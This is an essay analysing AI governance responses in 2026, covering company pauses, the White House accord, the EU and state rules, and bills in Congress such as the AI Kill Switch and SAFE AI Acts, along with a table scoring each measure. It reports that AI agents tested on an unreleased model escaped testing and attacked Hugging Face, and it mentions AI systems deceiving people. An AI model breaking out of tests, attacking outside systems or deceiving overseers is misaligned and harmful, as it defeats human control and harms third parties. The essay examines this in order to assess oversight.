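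Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The short wait isn't necessarily hypocritical, because only a law would make Anthropic's domestic rivals wait too, but it suggests how much restraint the company thinks it can risk without one.

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They would let the limits rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes them saying they "would rather never build superintelligence"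 than give up humanity's control over its future. They asked other developers to make the same commitment.

OpenAI wants to base its thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gives the correct next word a 10% probability has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it 20% has a perplexity of 5. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own progress, although the figures are commercially sensitive.

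That could help rivals check on each other, but only if they all measured perplexity on the same text and none had trained on it. Perplexity is also a poor measure of how a model acts. Developers often train a model to carry out long tasks after it has learned to predict text, which can make it much more dangerous without improving its predictions. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents working together, and probably no one could have foreseen it from the perplexity of the model behind them. OpenAI also proposes other evaluations, and says the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, which is closer to what went wrong in July.

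Neither statement satisfied people who want to stop AI development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that safety experts argued Amodei's plan would fail to prevent the most dangerous advances. Amodei had already called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he didn't say what evidence would persuade it.

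### What governments had in force

The White House preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Nobody can enforce it in court. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire their auditors. A company can meet that deadline without passing an audit, and a company that chooses its own auditor may choose a lenient one. Amodei welcomed the accord but, according to InfoCom, argued that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments could put the public at risk.

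The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could let a government quickly tell its rival that it didn't cause an incident, which might avoid the confusion over blame that divided players in RAND's exercise about rogue AI agents. But discussing incidents doesn't limit what AI either country builds.

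American states had gone further. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. An annual audit can check whether a company follows its own rules, but a company whose rules are too weak can pass every audit and still be dangerous.

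In Europe, the AI Act already required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce this with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. A few days earlier, a new law had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire, until December 2027 and August 2028. The delay came within a week of OpenAI's disclosure of the July attack, but governments had already negotiated it. It affects the duties least relevant to losing control of a superintelligent system.

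The California and EU rules are the strongest evidence that governments can act in time, because legislators passed them before the summer's incidents. That timing also means the rules can't show whether governments learned from those incidents.

### What Congress proposed

By 17 September, eleven AI bills had passed through committee since the start of the summer, but none had reached the floor of the House of Representatives (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Amodei had complained about such slowness even before the July attack, comparing political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

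Some politicians moved quickly. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the largest systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill apparently would not have covered it.

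The penalties may also be too small. In the two-player game, a penalty worked only if it was larger than what a player gained from haste. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day, far more than the roughly $1.4 million a day taken in by a company earning $500 million a year from its system, the bill's minimum. But a company earning a hundred times as much could pay the maximum fine with about 15% of its revenue.

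The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is much stricter. According to Kyler (2026), in *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort*, it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safeguards. Kyler, who campaigns on the environmental harm of data centres, doubts that milder safeguards would work, because AI systems are increasingly able to deceive people. He also thinks the whole world would have to take part. An American ban that nobody else joined would remove the danger from American companies, but the rest of the world could still race to build superintelligence.

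Three other proposals explain in more detail how oversight would work. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

The revised FRONTIER Act, from the Democratic representative Lori Trahan, is the least demanding because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, less than three months before he proposed it, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that independent monitors inside AI companies were one of the most promising suggestions.

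Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. The tests would cover unreleased models such as those involved in July. Developers would be liable when their models harmed outsiders in ways nobody intended. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require people to stay in charge of AI research, which would in effect let it ban research done entirely by AI. The act's sponsors published an outline on 19 November, and Targeted News Service lists the release of a discussion draft on 2 December.

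The draft's one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies should show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. But most of the Act's measures would not start until 18 months after it became law, though the power to order an emergency halt would start almost immediately. Eighteen months is more than a third of the four years in which, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

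None of these proposals had become law by early December. Any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in January will have to be reintroduced. The Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. If Trump, who opposes slowing AI down, vetoed a bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House to override him. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan laws but thinks divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

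The AI measures with the best chance of passing before January were restrictions on selling chips to China. Lawmakers were negotiating them as part of a defence bill that has to pass by the end of the year, and Amodei publicly supported three of them. He argues that a larger lead over China would allow American companies to be careful. It might, but the companies could also use up the lead racing each other. In the models of rivalry, the side that falls further behind may also be the least willing to pause.

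### How the measures score

The table rates the main measures by the four tests of protecting ourselves well. The scores for proportion assume the danger is at least 1%, and the scores for bills assume Congress passes them in their current form.

| Measure | Early enough | Actual hazard | In proportion | Lasting | Binding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's September pause | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
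| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| White House accord | Partly | Partly | No | Unclear | No |
| US–China dialogue | Yes | Partly | No | Unclear | No |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| California's law | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois's audits | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | From 2028 |
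| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Unclear | Partly | Partly | Yes | Not passed |
| MONITOR Act | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Yes | Not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not passed |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Yes | Yes | Only if the danger is large | Yes | Not passed |

Many of these scores are debatable. "Early enough" means before an irreversible disaster. OpenAI's September pause gets only "partly" because its agents had already broken into another company. MONITOR gets "partly" for the hazard because its licence applies when a company releases a model, but the agents that caused trouble in July had not yet been released. Someone who put the danger at one in a million would give the accord a "yes" for proportion and call the ban absurd.

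But no measure both passes all four tests and is binding. The companies' own measures addressed the hazard most directly, but the companies could end them at any time. The rules already in force will last longer, but they mostly require companies to assess and report risks. Congress had not yet passed the bills that would do the most.

### Warnings heeded, or only heard

An optimist would stress how quickly companies and lawmakers responded. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. Ten weeks later, six companies had signed an accord, and within about four and a half months of the disclosure, members of Congress had published a draft that would let the government limit the pace of AI development. By comparison, governments took two years after the discovery of the ozone hole to agree on the Montreal Protocol.

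Politicians also changed what they were willing to propose. A bipartisan draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The first FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have set uniform national rules to avoid what its sponsors saw as a patchwork of state laws (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By December, all three leading bills left stronger state laws in place.

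Even so, a pessimist can point out that the companies were still free to do almost everything they could do in June. OpenAI's August pause lasted weeks, and a more capable model came out just after it. Anthropic's delay will end in January unless the company extends it. The accord depends on goodwill. Congress had published a lot of draft legislation but passed none of it, much as governments had produced reviews and promises between disease outbreaks.

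The pessimist describes early December more accurately, since nothing binding had come out of the summer. But laws usually take longer than five months to pass, so the lack of one doesn't amount to a refusal. If there is still no law at the end of 2027, the pessimist will have a much stronger case.

### Why the motives are hard to separate

Companies and politicians who learned in 2026 that AI was more dangerous than they had thought should keep acting on that knowledge after news coverage fades. Those who acted for publicity or money may stop when they no longer benefit. All three motives led to much the same behavior in 2026, so it is hard to tell from that behavior who had learned something.

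At Anthropic, for example, caution is hard to separate from self-interest. The company listed its shares on 19 November in the largest initial offering in history, and published its plan to slow down eleven days later. The shares rose that day, by 5% or by more than 10% depending on the report. This could mean that investors like a careful company, but the shares were also recovering from a fall the week before. Anthropic's security work protects the public from anyone who might steal its models, but it also protects the company's most valuable property.

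The company's position on regulation also changed. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. He concluded that Anthropic had put its business interests first. Six weeks later, Amodei asked for binding tests, a power to block models and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Under his proposal, companies would stay liable for harm even if they had followed every rule.

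Anthropic may have thought harder about the danger, or the criticism may have embarrassed it. It may also have seen that a strong law was coming anyway, since the Democrats had won both houses of Congress in between. The FRONTIER Act also changed soon after that election. The bill still restricted the states when its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, but Trahan's version of 19 November, about two weeks after the vote, let states go further. This suggests that the election did more than the attack to change that part of the bill. An optimist could fairly answer that elections are one way societies learn.

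OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit. If so, that suggests OpenAI was sincere, because a company has less reason to pause for publicity when pausing hurts its business. But nobody outside OpenAI can check the claim. OpenAI had also begun selling GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it paused with a new product on the market, as Anthropic did in November.

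A short delay can be weak evidence that a company sincerely fears the danger, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose we initially think the company is equally likely to be sincere or to only want to look careful. If a sincere company would announce a six-week delay 60% of the time and an insincere one 40% of the time, seeing the delay should raise our confidence that the company is sincere from 50% to only 60%. Now suppose the company instead holds back for six months while a rival sells a better model. If a sincere company would do that 30% of the time and an insincere one 3% of the time, seeing it should raise our confidence from 50% to 91%.

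The warnings' effect on governments is also hard to isolate, because the attacks, the election and a scandal over Nvidia chips that may have reached China all happened within five months. No one can compare what the United States did with what it would have done if the agents had stayed inside their tests. A longer record would help, because incidents, elections and scandals would eventually happen at different times.

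### Two harder tests

The first harder test will come when a company has to hold back while a rival is ahead. Amodei has said that Anthropic could delay its next model again if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Suppose a competitor releases a clearly better model in January and Anthropic hasn't met its own targets. If Anthropic starts training anyway, its earlier restraint depended on being level or ahead, as its February policy would lead us to expect. If it waits, and lets its evaluators confirm that it missed the targets, commercial motives become a much less plausible explanation for its restraint. Anthropic could make this test more convincing by publishing the targets beforehand. OpenAI could make its own restraint easier to test by saying exactly what its monitors would have to catch before it trained a model beyond its first threshold.

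Audits under the accord will be a smaller version of the same test. Most auditors will probably find something wrong, and we can then see whether a company changes its plans when following the auditor's advice would mean giving up a release.

Governments will have acted in time if a binding rule is in force before developers take the next large step in capability. If Congress passes a bill after that step, it may still be useful, but the danger would already have arrived. If the SAFE AI Act became law in March 2027 with its 18-month delay, most of its measures would start in September 2028. Congress could shorten the delay, or start with the rules on testing models before internal use, since unreleased models caused the July attack. To judge whether a rule came in time, people would also have to agree in advance on what counts as a large step. OpenAI's proposed thresholds could be a start,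 if someone other than the developers measures capability.
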